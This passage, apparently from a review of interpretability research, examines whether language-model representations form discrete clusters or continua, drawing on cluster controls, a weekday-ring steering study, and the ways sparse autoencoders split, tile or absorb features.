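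Shuffling is simpler but easier to misread. Shuffling each neuron's values separately across inputs preserves each neuron's distribution but removes the relations between neurons. Suppose two neurons have equal variance, a joint Gaussian distribution and a correlation of 0.9. Two-means clustering removes about 60% of their variance before shuffling and 32% afterwards. The difference comes entirely from the correlation. Shuffling category labels is a good control for a different claim, that clusters match those categories, because it shows how much agreement arises by chance.

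Running the same inputs through an untrained network of the same design shows which clusters come from the data and the design rather than from training. If photographs of horses and frogs are already far apart in a network with random weights, training did not create the gap. Janiak and colleagues used this control when studying steps in language models.

Finally, clusters should reappear in data that wasn't used to find them. This check is essential in spaces with many dimensions. Suppose we have 500 random points in 512 dimensions and divide them into two groups by tossing a coin. There is almost certainly a direction along which every point in one group has the value −1 and every point in the other has the value 1. A dip test along that direction would detect two perfect peaks, but they would disappear in new points drawn from the same distribution.

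To avoid finding false clusters, we can choose the clusters and the direction on one half of the data and test for a gap between the clusters on the other half. Finding similar clusters in both halves isn't enough, because two-means will cut a single Gaussian cloud across the middle every time if the cloud is much longer in one direction than in the others.

### Same-word neighbourhoods

Language models are an obvious place to look for clusters, because the same word occurs in many contexts. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) took Wikipedia passages that ended in a noun and recorded the noun's representation at every layer. Their main model was Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. Each dataset had 10,000 passages, but the number of different nouns ranged from 1 to 10,000.

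For each representation, they measured the share of its nearest neighbours that came from the same word. They set the number of neighbours to the number of other examples of that word in the dataset, so with 1,000 nouns and ten passages for each, they used nine. In the early and middle layers, the share was close to 1 in every dataset they tested. It fell in the later layers, to around 0.2–0.4 at the end for the datasets with the most varied nouns.

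The study measures neighbours and does not test for separate peaks. Even so, a share close to 1 is quite strong evidence of separation. If all nine of an example's nearest neighbours share its word, every other example of that word is closer to it than any example of a different word. Neighbouring stretches of a continuum would give a lower share. If we spaced points evenly along a line and gave each run of ten its own label, the average share would be only about 0.72.

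It is less clear that training produced the separation. Since every occurrence of a token starts from the same vector and each layer only adds to it, same-word groups would probably appear in an untrained network too. Osman and colleagues compare their results with the share expected if words were completely mixed, which is about 1 in 1,000 for 1,000 nouns. An untrained Qwen3-8B would be a stricter comparison, especially for the last layers.

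Their study also shows how the choice of data can create a false difference. Nouns appeared to have a higher intrinsic dimension than prepositions across nearly all layers, but the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When the researchers used 25 words of each kind, with 400 examples per word, prepositions had the higher dimension. The estimate describes how a single word varies with context when each word has enough examples for the nearest neighbours all to come from that word, but with few examples the neighbours come from different words and it describes the spread of the vocabulary instead. Comparing clusters between categories likewise requires samples with the same number of words and the same number of examples per word.

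### Clusters in a model's susceptibilities

Gordon and colleagues looked for clusters in the susceptibilities of Pythia-14M, a very small language model, rather than in its activations. Susceptibilities describe how parts of the network would respond if a particular token in a particular context became slightly more common in the training data.

To estimate these, they sampled many slightly altered versions of the trained weights. For each part of the network, such as an attention head, they measured how the extra error from altering that part varied with the error on the chosen token. Pythia-14M has 32 such parts, so each token in its context had a list of 32 numbers. They computed 780,000 of these lists, 60,000 from each of 13 sources that included code, legal documents and scientific papers.

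They linked each list to its 45 nearest neighbours and searched the resulting network for groups with low conductance:

conductance = weight of links leaving the group / total weight of links of its members

Each search started from a random point and ranked other points by how often a random walk from there would visit them. The algorithm then cut the ranking where the conductance was lowest. Early searches mostly landed in a large, dense "main body", where the best cut included nearly every point that the walk had reached. The algorithm rejected these results, excluded their points as starting places and tried again elsewhere.

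It found 510 clusters, with an average of 976 members. Many reflected a token's function. Asterisks used for multiplication were in different clusters from asterisks used to format text. The variable names "h", "u" and "y" shared a cluster when they followed a multiplication sign. About half the clusters (259) matched a feature from a sparse autoencoder trained on a larger Pythia model.

Measuring conductance comes closer to testing for gaps than k-means does, because it compares links inside a group with links across its edge. But random sets of points, which have a conductance of about 1, are a weak baseline, because any compact piece of a smooth cloud scores lower. On an evenly spaced line where each point links to its 45 nearest neighbours, 1,000 consecutive points have a conductance of about 0.01, with no gap at either end. The effect is weaker in 32 dimensions, where far more of a piece's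 links cross its edge. A Gaussian surrogate with the same number of dimensions would show how many of the 510 clusters are more than a smooth cloud would produce.

The researchers did run a different control, using weights altered by plain Gaussian noise instead of the sampled weights, which depend on how the model's error changes around the trained weights. The algorithm still found 288 clusters, though they were smaller and contained less varied tokens. The number of clusters therefore depends a good deal on how the researchers measure the response.

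The best evidence that the clusters are real is that they hold together in larger models. Gordon and colleagues recomputed the susceptibilities with Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, and the original clusters still had conductance well below 1. However, a smooth cloud could also keep its neighbourhoods from one model to the next. New searches in the larger models found between 241 and 358 clusters, but the method finds clusters around a large main body that it does not divide. The results support many local groups, but not the view that all of the model's responses fall into separate peaks.

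### Matching people's categories

A cluster analysis can agree well with human categories without finding any gaps between clusters. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 language models with three classic psychology experiments from the 1970s, in which people judged how well 1,049 items, such as "robin" or "chair", fitted 34 categories, such as "bird" or "furniture".

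The researchers took each item's vector from the model's input layer and from its later layers, where the item appeared in a short sentence. They grouped the vectors using k-means, with K equal to the number of human categories. They then compared these clusters with the human categories using adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for agreement by chance. The average was about 0.45 at the input layer and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, at least as high as models a hundred times its size.

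In OLMo-7B, agreement rose during training, from near zero early on to about 0.45 after 100,000 steps. But k-means partitions the data whether or not there are gaps, so these scores do not test for separate peaks. For example, two equal classes whose centres are two standard deviations apart together form a single peak, yet splitting them at the midpoint still gives an adjusted mutual information of about 0.37.

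Shani and colleagues also concluded that language models compress concepts more efficiently than people do. They scored each grouping by its rate plus β times its distortion, with β set to 1, and treated lower scores as better. Distortion was the average squared distance between an item's vector and its cluster's centre. The k-means clusters scored lower than the human categories for every number of clusters (K) they tried.

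This comparison favours k-means because k-means searches for the grouping that minimises the distance term in that space, while the human categories come from people's judgements, made without reference to the model's vectors. The same gap would appear in data that contain no concepts. For points drawn from a single bell curve, splitting at the mean and splitting by coin toss both use one bit, but splitting at the mean removes 64% of the variance and the coin toss removes almost none. The lower scores are therefore weak evidence about whether models compress more than people, or whether compression has produced clusters.

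The researchers also tested whether models arrange items within a category as people do. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so the vector for "robin" should be closer to the vector for "bird". The correlation between this closeness and human typicality ratings was 0.38 for BERT at the input layer and below 0.15 for most models that generate text. A model can therefore place items in roughly the right groups without matching how people arrange them within each group.

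### Counting peaks and counting ideas

Even a reliable count of density peaks might not tell us how many concepts there are. This is easy to see in a dispute about the outputs of language models, which anyone can read. Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models to write metaphors about time and reported that the answers formed two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". They took this as a sign of an "Artificial Hivemind", in which different models converge on the same few ideas.

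Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the experiment with 15 newer models, each answering 50 times. An embedding model turned the 750 answers into vectors. The two-cluster claim had rested on a two-dimensional plot of such vectors, but across 12 topics, two dimensions captured only 25–41% of the variance. In the higher-dimensional space, a mixture model with BIC selected 31 clusters for the topic of time, HDBSCAN found 11, and a method based on a graph of neighbours estimated 14.

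The number of clusters depended as much on the settings as on the method. Across the 12 topics, the median number of HDBSCAN clusters fell from 32.5 to 4 when the researchers raised the minimum cluster size from 5 answers to 50. They therefore rely only on the finding that there are more than two clusters, not on an exact count.

They also had a language model read the answers and record what each one compared time to. Some answers gave several metaphors. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers, sculptors in 18.4%, pickpockets in 16.4% and weavers in 13.6%. There were 37 different comparisons, but most were rare. The researchers therefore calculated an effective number of comparisons, which is the exponential of the entropy of the shares. It equals 3 if three comparisons are equally common. It was 6.2 for all the answers and 1.9 for the 617 that gave a single metaphor.

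Different methods find 11, 14 or 31 clusters in the same answers, and 37, 6.2 or 1.9 kinds of comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues note that density peaks need not match groups based on content. Embeddings also reflect length, wording and style, so answers that share an idea can form several clusters. A rare idea may have too few examples to form a cluster at all.

The original models' answers show a similar mismatch. HDBSCAN found only two or three clusters in samples of 750 answers. The clusters were not an even division between rivers and weavers, although their small number might seem to support the original claim. In the full set of 2,150 answers, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%.

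The dispute also concerned a control that was too weak. Jiang and colleagues treated a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a sign that two answers had converged, and used answers to unrelated prompts as their control. The median similarity of those answers was about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt. Their median similarity was 0.70–0.72, and 20–32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remained, but much less than the first comparison suggested.

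The answers that compared time to a river made 49 different points about time, for example that no moment can be kept. Whether they express one idea or 49 depends on how finely the reader divides ideas, which a density estimate cannot determine. These vectors come from a separate embedding model, not from inside the models that wrote the answers, but the same problem applies to internal representations.

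## The weekday circle, seven states or a continuous ring

A week has seven days, so researchers studying weekdays don't have to decide what to count. Language models represent the days in a circle, in calendar order. Researchers disagree about whether this circle is a continuous ring, with meaningful positions between Monday and Tuesday, or seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle.

### Finding the circle

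In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for features that need more than one direction. They used sparse autoencoders for the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, grouped similar dictionary directions, and then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In both models, one group produced a circle of weekdays and another a circle of months. GPT-2 also had a circle for the years of the twentieth century.

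Two measures test whether each circle is a single two-dimensional feature. The separability index is the lowest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations of the plane. For GPT-2's weekdays it was 0.95 bits, so the coordinates are not independent. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band around a line. It was 0.475, lower than for most other groups. Neither index tests for gaps between the days. The mixture index would be about 0.29 for seven exact corners and 0.22 for an evenly filled ring, a small difference compared with the measured value.

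The group then tested whether models use the circle to answer questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral got 31 of 49 weekday questions right and Llama 3 8B got 29. GPT-2 also has the circle but got only 8, so having the circle does not guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

The researchers fitted a linear map from the activation at the word "Monday" to a point on a circle. They moved that point to another day's position and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the questions. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day. The effect disappeared after about layer 17 in Mistral. By then, the model had copied the day to the last word of the question.

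They also moved the point to positions on and off the circle in Mistral, and the model's top answer depended mainly on the angle. But they recorded only the top answer, which has to switch abruptly somewhere even if the probabilities change gradually.

These experiments show that the calculation gets the day from the circle, but the model may not add days by rotating the circle. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) builds on a finding by Feucht and colleagues that Llama-3.1-8B treats month questions as ordinary addition. To find the month four months after June, the model represents June as 6 and adds 4, using circular codes that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. The two findings are compatible, because an early circle could identify the month and later layers could convert it to a number.

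Engels and colleagues acknowledged that ordinary weekday activations leave gaps between neighbouring days on the circle. To test whether activations could fall in those gaps, they gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The activations for the early phrases moved towards the previous day and those for the late phrases towards the next, which suggested that the circle might represent time continuously.

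### Smooth steering near the output

More evidence for a continuous ring came from Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B similar questions and averaged its activations at layer 28 of 32 for each correct answer. They drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, or centroids, then replaced the model's activation with each of 50 successive points along the curve.

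Moving along the curve from Monday to Thursday shifted the probability steadily from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Moving in a straight line across the circle made it jump between days that are not neighbours. For weekdays, distances along the curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances between the model's output probabilities, compared with 0.89 for straight-line distances. However, seven centroids give only 21 pairs, and none includes a point between two days.

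The smooth steering does cover the points between days, but it may reveal little about the representation. With so few layers left, the model turns an activation into scores for the possible answers fairly directly. Suppose the score for Monday minus the score for Tuesday falls evenly from 3 to −3 along the path. Considering only those two answers, Monday's probability falls from 95% at the start to 82% a quarter of the way along, 50% halfway, 18% at three quarters and 5% at the end. Any path between two answers would give a similar blend, even if natural inputs never produced activations on it.

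### Steps at layer 2

Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment much earlier in the network. They used 20 ordinary sentences, such as "On Monday, she missed her train", with each of the seven days. They averaged the activations at the weekday token and fitted the same kind of closed curve through the averages. To steer a sentence about Monday, they replaced its activation a with

a + σ(u) − c

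where σ(u) is the point at position u on the curve and c is Monday's centroid. They then measured the effect on later layers and on the next-word probabilities at the end of the sentence.

When they steered Llama-3.1-8B at layer 2, moving along the curve had little effect near a weekday and a large effect between weekdays, so the output changed in seven steps. This contrast grew through the later layers. Steering at layer 28 instead gave a smoother response, as Wurgaft and colleagues had found.

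The same contrast appeared with Wurgaft and colleagues' arithmetic questions, which also show that the two groups were steering different things. At layer 2, the weekday token already identifies the day in the question, while the position where the answer will appear contains no usable information about the day. Gupta and colleagues could steer the answer from the weekday token until about layer 14, with roughly 70% success, and from the answer position only after layer 18. Smooth changes from steering the answer at layer 28 are therefore compatible with steps from steering the question's day at layer 2.

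To measure sensitivity directly, they used the Jacobian. If x is the activation at layer 2 and y is the later activation, the Jacobian J is the table of slopes

Jᵢⱼ = ∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ

and a small push v changes y by about Jv. The square root of the sum of all the squared slopes, called the Frobenius norm, is proportional to the typical response to a push in a random direction. For a unit step t along the ring, the response is |Jt|.

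In the earlier example of dogs and wolves, the output σ(20x) has a slope of 5 at the border between the classes and only 0.05 at x = 0.3, where the network is already confident. The weekday ring shows a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Gupta and colleagues measured the Jacobian at 56 angles and 17 distances from the centre. In Llama, sensitivity had seven minima, one at each weekday, which extended outwards like spokes. The table shows how many times more sensitive each model was between the days than at them.

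| Direction of the push | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction outside the ring's space | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions (Frobenius norm) | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

In Llama and Mistral, the contrast is large along the ring but small in other directions. GPT-2 XL shows the pattern only weakly, and only along the ring. So there is good evidence that Llama and Mistral respond in steps along the ring, but weaker evidence that each day sits in a region that is stable in every direction.

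### What a plateau means

Researchers call these flat stretches activation plateaus. Janiak and colleagues found them between prompts unrelated to weekdays. A path between two prompts usually crossed only one sharp border, even though hundreds or thousands of the network's internal switches flipped along the way.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, traced plateaus to the network's feed-forward blocks. They blended the activations of two prompts in GPT-2 Large and followed the effect through the later layers. Each layer flattened the plateaus further and sharpened the border between them. Holding the feed-forward output constant along the path between the two prompts' activations removed the plateaus, while holding the attention output constant made little difference. This explains why steering at layer 28 looks smoother than steering at layer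 2, since fewer feed-forward blocks remain to sharpen the response.

One explanation for plateaus is that networks correct small errors, such as interference between features that share neurons. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, looked for signs of this in six models. They pushed activations in directions that stood for a single concept, such as gender or wealth, and in mixtures of two such directions. They modelled the response as depending on

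w₁|v₁|ᵖ + w₂|v₂|ᵖ

where v₁ and v₂ are the sizes of the push along the two concepts, and w₁ and w₂ are the model's sensitivities to them. If p = 2, no pair of directions is special. They found p ≈ 2.3, which means that an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to go about 5% further to leave the plateau. Random directions gave p ≈ 2.

The effect is small, but it fits the idea that later layers suppress disturbances unless they line up with a feature. Another, simpler reason to expect plateaus is that a model must be insensitive to most small differences to respond correctly to many slightly different inputs.

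Gupta and colleagues take low sensitivity as a sign that a point resembles the activations that real inputs produce. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* supports this with its finding that artificial activations lacked the plateaus that surround real ones. But the dogs and wolves are a counterexample in principle, because their photographs are most common where the slope is steepest. High sensitivity between Monday and Tuesday therefore does not prove that natural text never produces activations there, and Gupta and colleagues agree that the link between sensitivity and real activations needs more study. They also looked for inputs that might fill the gaps between days.

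### Looking for something between the days

Time of day is the obvious candidate. Gupta and colleagues used sentences such as "It was 7pm on Monday", with 22 different hours for each day, and recorded the activation at the weekday token. Later times moved the activation towards the next day, as Engels and colleagues had reported, but by at most 6.30°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Even if every day spread by that much in both directions, the narrowest gap would still be more than 30° wide.

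Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Most of the information about the hour lay outside the plane of the ring, which held 0.2% of the variation between hours.

They then tested whether the small shift mattered, using prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours (about a minute). A push of the same size along a direction outside the ring, the one that separated "early" from "late", moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. This is strong evidence that Llama does not use the ring to represent the time of day.

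To test whether a point between Monday and Wednesday means "Monday or Wednesday", the researchers wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Wednesday, her flight leaves", varying how strongly each one favoured either day. The points stayed near the two days' spokes instead of moving around the ring as the balance changed. When the sentence favoured neither day, they were 21–27% closer to the centre than when it named one day with certainty, but at almost the same angle. Averaging all the points would have hidden this, because the average of a Monday group and a Wednesday group lies between them even if no single point does.

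Saying that a flight leaves sometimes on Monday and sometimes on Wednesday describes a varied schedule rather than uncertainty about the day, but wordings that expressed real uncertainty, such as "perhaps" or percentages, gave the same pattern. The test is weakest between neighbouring days, such as Monday and Tuesday, because their spokes were too close together to separate the groups clearly.

Finally, the group collected 49,678 excerpts from web pages, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. They used about a third of them to find the plane of the ring and studied the other 32,799. At first the days were not clearly separate. The points for each day had a typical scatter of 0.65 times the ring's radius, and neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. If the scatter is equal in all directions and bell-shaped, neighbouring days are 1.96 standard deviations apart, just short of the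 2 that two equal groups need to form separate peaks.

To find out what caused the scatter, the researchers replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six weekdays. The preceding text mostly moved all seven points together without rotating them. Subtracting the average of each excerpt's seven points reduced the scatter to 0.23 radii. By the same calculation, neighbouring days were then about 5.5 standard deviations apart, and the points formed seven clear clusters.

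So context doesn't move Monday's representation towards Tuesday's. But the seven clusters are clear only relative to the context, and the raw activations in the plane may have no dip in density between neighbouring days, though other directions could still separate the days. The result is stronger evidence for seven states if later layers can account for the shift that context causes, which the experiment did not test.

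### Seven words in the vocabulary

All the excerpts end in one of seven tokens, and by layer 2 the network has had few steps in which to change their starting vectors. We would therefore expect some gaps between the days from the vocabulary alone, whatever the model has learned about time.

The vocabulary does not explain the steps as easily. Janiak and colleagues measured nearly straight curves in networks with random weights, although those networks also received separate tokens. Training must therefore have helped produce the sharp response, perhaps because the model never had to handle a point between two days.

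The output vocabulary might also be responsible for the seven peaks, because steering from Monday to Tuesday changes the scores for the weekday names even in sentences where the model is very unlikely to name a day next. Gupta and colleagues removed 14 weekday tokens from the output (each name with and without a leading space). The overall response became much weaker, but its seven peaks remained. The score for each weekday name changed mostly near its own day, while the tokens whose scores changed seven times around the ring were unrelated words. The output vectors of these words were no more similar to those of the weekdays than random words' were. The weekday names therefore strengthen the pattern but don't explain all of it.

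The ring could still be continuous if it takes a different route between the days from the fitted curve. The high sensitivity might then show only that the curve had left the ring. The measurements at other distances from the centre partly address this possibility, because they cover routes that pass inside or outside the curve, but they do not cover routes through other dimensions.

Researchers could best separate these explanations by using text that picks out a time without naming a day, such as "an hour after Monday ended". They could also train a small model on a calendar with a separate token for each of the 168 hours in a week. If the hours filled the ring without steps, the seven steps in existing models would probably come from having only seven day names.

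### Quantities with values in between

No day lies between Monday and Tuesday, so the weekday ring can't show how networks represent quantities that have many intermediate values. The number of characters in a line of text is a better case. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model receives only tokens, so it has to track how many characters have appeared since the last break.

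The researchers averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages traced a twisted curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. The researchers could change whether the model broke the line by replacing the average for the true count with the average for another, so the model uses this representation.

Linear classifiers predicted the count from the activations with a typical error of 5 characters, so neighbouring counts seem to overlap. Gurnee and colleagues also found ten dictionary features that each respond to a range of counts. The error alone does not prove that the code is continuous, because a model that rounded every count to one of ten evenly spaced values, 15 characters apart, would have a similar typical error of about 4.3.

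The shape of the curve is better evidence. If the model rounded strictly, all the counts in a range would share one average. If it chose at random between the two nearest values, the averages would lie on straight lines between ten corners. The actual averages follow a smoother curve, and only the curve rebuilt from the ten features has slight kinks. This suggests that the features divide a continuum rather than mark ten separate states.

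Whole numbers can also form clusters on a circle. In the circular codes that Todd and colleagues studied, a number's position depends on its remainder, so a circle that repeats every 10 has only ten positions. Fine-tuning Llama on month questions made the groups at these positions tighter. Years and ages have more values, but they are also whole numbers, with no year between 1950 and 1951. Whether the values form separate clusters depends on how far apart neighbouring values are compared with the scatter around each. Weekdays in a fixed context are about 5.5 standard deviations apart, while a difference of one character in line length is much smaller than the typical error in reading that length.

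Wurgaft and colleagues also studied a continuous quantity, the position of a car driving out of a valley. They trained a network to predict video frames of the car, and the network's activations followed a curve. Moving along the curve produced frames in which the car moved smoothly up the hill, while taking a straight path between two points produced a blurred car that then jumped. The group calculated probabilities for the car's position from distances between activations, so those probabilities had to agree with the curve to some extent. The frames are more independent evidence because the network generated them.

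Like the calendar dates in word embeddings, these cases suggest that training can preserve a continuum, but they do not show whether later layers respond evenly along it. A common way to evaluate a curve would not detect an uneven response. For example, *MAxBench* (2026) samples points along a fitted curve, inserts them into a language model and checks whether the output is a valid value of the concept. A weekday ring whose output changed in seven abrupt steps could pass this test, because every point would still produce the name of a day.

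Gupta and colleagues leave tests on continuous quantities such as colour to future work, but the character count would suit their method. Researchers could fit a curve through the activations for every tenth count, check whether the real activations for the skipped counts lie on it, and then measure sensitivity along it. Roughly even sensitivity would support a continuum, while dips near the ten features would suggest that those features mark real states. A steep response near the end of the line would not be evidence for either view, because the model has to predict there whether a new line starts.

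## What feature dictionaries show and what they impose

The ten features that divide Claude 3.5 Haiku's character counts into ranges came from a feature dictionary, as did many of the separate concepts that researchers have reported in language models. Researchers usually build these dictionaries with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder produces a list of separate directions even when the network's representation is a continuum, so the list alone is weak evidence that concepts are discrete.

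### How a sparse autoencoder builds its list

A sparse autoencoder takes the activation vector a from one layer of a trained network and computes

f = ReLU(Wa + b)

â = Df + c

The first line is the encoder. It gives one number for each dictionary entry, and the ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The bias b is usually negative, so it acts as a threshold that an entry has to exceed before it fires. The second line rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the entries, which are the columns of D and usually have length 1, plus a constant c. Training minimises the average of

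|a − â|² + λ × (sum of the numbers in f)

where λ is the price of using the dictionary. Some versions charge for each active entry instead, or keep only the k largest numbers and set the rest to zero.

The dictionary has more entries than the layer has dimensions because the method assumes that the network stores many rarely active features in superposition. The method can work very well when that assumption holds. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) generated data from four independently active, perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space. An autoencoder with four entries recovered all four.

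### A circle cut into arcs

Now suppose the activations fill a circle of radius 1 evenly. The dictionary has n evenly spaced entries in the plane of the circle, and only one can fire at a time. The best choice is the entry closest in angle. If the activation lies at an angle φ from that entry, the entry fires with strength cos φ and leaves a squared error of sin² φ. The average error is

½(1 − sin(2π/n)/(2π/n)) ≈ π²/(3n²)

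With 12 entries, the error is 2.3% of the variance. Each entry fires only on its own 30° arc. If the circle represented the time of year, the entries might look like twelve separate concepts, and their borders could fall anywhere.

The strengths would look discrete too. Each entry's strength is zero on most of the circle and between 0.97 and 1 on its arc, so a histogram would show two groups with a gap between them. The gap comes from the rule that only one entry may fire at a time.

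Accurate reconstruction doesn't reveal the problem, because the dictionary would explain the same share of the variance for a ring as for a single round, bell-shaped cloud in the same plane. The cloud's points are also spread evenly over all angles, so the same 12 entries would explain 97.7% of its variance too.

Two entries could represent the circle exactly. If the constant c shifts the starting point to (−1, −1), one entry can fire with strength 1 + cos θ and the other with 1 + sin θ. Both strengths vary smoothly around the whole circle. (Without the shift, it takes at least three entries, because strengths can't be negative.) But if each active entry adds a penalty of λ, this code's total is 2λ, while the total for the arcs is λ plus their error. At λ = 0.01, the arcs have the lower total once there are 19 of them. For any positive λ, cutting the circle into arcs gives the lower total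 if the dictionary is large enough, although the extra entries are then unavailable for other features.

### Spanning, tiling and dilution

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Goodfire, studied which of these solutions occur in real dictionaries. They say a dictionary "captures" a manifold if a small, fixed set of entries spans it and fires on all of it, as in the two-entry code. It "tiles" the manifold if different entries cover different regions. If each region has its own entry, they call the result "shattering". In "dilution", several redundant entries fire in each region, and the active set changes gradually along the manifold.

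They began with artificial data whose structure they knew. They placed 48 shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, in a 128-dimensional space and built each data point by adding points from four of them. They trained dictionaries of 512 entries that kept between 3 and 25 entries active. A small set of entries best reproduced each shape when about four were active. When more were active, redundant entries fired and each entry became less specific.

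Even the best of these dictionaries probably didn't fully span most shapes. A circle needs two active entries, a sphere three and a torus four, so representing four shapes at once takes about ten on average.

To study a real model, the group trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 dimensions. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 entries and were trained on 500 million tokens of text. Most explained about 85% of the variance. The group then collected activations for temperatures, ages, colours, years and other quantities, and added entries one at a time to see how many each shape needed. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of entries exceeded the number of dimensions the shape occupied. The dictionaries had therefore not captured the shapes compactly, and the group places them in the diluted regime.

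Some dictionary entries for years fired on every tenth year, following the last digit, while others carried information about the decade. Many responses rose and fell smoothly over a limited range of years, and neighbouring ranges overlapped. For weekdays, different entries responded most strongly to different days. A dictionary could produce that result whether the underlying representation is a continuous ring or seven discrete states.

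To find entries that belong together, the group recorded whether each one was on (s = 1) or off (s = −1) and fitted an Ising model, which physicists first used for magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

Here hᵢ accounts for how often entry i fires, and Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly entries i and j affect each other's chance of firing once the other entries are known. Couplings should be positive between entries that jointly span a manifold, negative between entries that shatter it, and mixed under dilution. In Llama, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as an unexpected group that tracked the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

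Negative couplings do not show that the underlying shape is continuous, because seven separate weekday states would also produce seven dictionary entries that exclude one another. Natural inputs that activate neighbouring entries together would be better evidence for a continuum. The researchers are cautious about the geometry and describe the word "manifold" as partly convention and partly hope.

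### When entries split

As a dictionary grows, one entry often splits into several. Chanin and colleagues give the example of "math" splitting into "algebra" and "geometry". In a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, they found separate entries for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and tokens that start with a capital "L".

Splitting may seem to offer a test for discreteness, since endless splitting would suggest a continuum and splitting that stops would suggest separate points. On the circle, doubling the number of entries halves the arcs and cuts the error to about a quarter, however many there are already. Seven tight clusters need only seven entries, and an eighth adds nothing.

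Discrete features can also keep splitting as a dictionary grows. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a 2024 essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a hypothetical model that represents coloured shapes, with three colours and three shapes. Six directions are enough, with two active for each object. A larger dictionary could instead learn nine entries, one for each combination, and activate only one per object. The sparsity penalty favours this even though colour and shape are both discrete. With ten attributes of three values each, the dictionary could grow from 30 entries to 59,049, one for each combination.

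Features can also stop splitting even when the underlying concept is continuous. Increasing the entries for the circle from 24 to 48 recovers only another 0.4% of its variance, and a dictionary of limited size might reduce error more by using those entries for other concepts. Tracking one concept across many dictionary sizes would be more informative. The error with n entries should keep falling in proportion to 1/n² if the concept is a smooth curve, but level off at a value set by the scatter around each point if the concept is a set of separate points.

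Comparing dictionaries of the same layer can also help distinguish a continuum from separate clusters. We can rotate the 12 entries on the circle by any angle and get an equally good dictionary, whereas tight clusters fix where the entries should go. Bhalla and colleagues found that the directions learned by different autoencoders agreed only weakly, but that the dictionaries arranged the points of a particular manifold in very similar ways. This is consistent with a continuum that each dictionary divides in different places. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the autoencoders' different designs, so repeated runs of a single design would be a cleaner comparison.

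### When one entry absorbs another

Absorption is more misleading than splitting because a feature that otherwise looks clear fails to activate in some cases where it should. Chanin and colleagues showed how it arises by changing their artificial example so that feature B was active only when feature A was, while keeping A active in 25% of the data and B in 5%.

When A and B are both active with strength 1, two separate entries add 2 to the penalty. A single entry pointing halfway between A and B can reproduce the same activation with a strength of √2, which adds only about 1.41. The reconstruction is perfect either way, so training favours the code with the lower penalty. The autoencoder learned an entry for A that fired only when B was absent, and an entry for B that included the direction of A.

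The same thing happened in Gemma 2 2B. One entry seemed to detect tokens that start with "S", and it matched the correct answers fairly well (an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect). But it did not fire on "short", and an entry specific to that word fired instead. The specific entry pointed only slightly in the "starts with S" direction, but it fired about five times as strongly as the general entry normally would, which compensated for the weak alignment.

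To check that the model relied on the "starts with S" part of the "short" entry, the researchers set the entry to zero while the model named the word's first letter. The model's preference for the correct letter fell sharply. When they removed that part first, deleting the rest of the entry had no significant effect. They found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds that others had published.

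An entry at zero therefore doesn't mean that the network lacks the feature. The network still represented the fact that "short" begins with "S", and a simple linear classifier could detect it. Treating the entry as a switch inside the network would be a mistake, because it was zero only as a result of the dictionary using fewer active entries.

### Patterns among the entries

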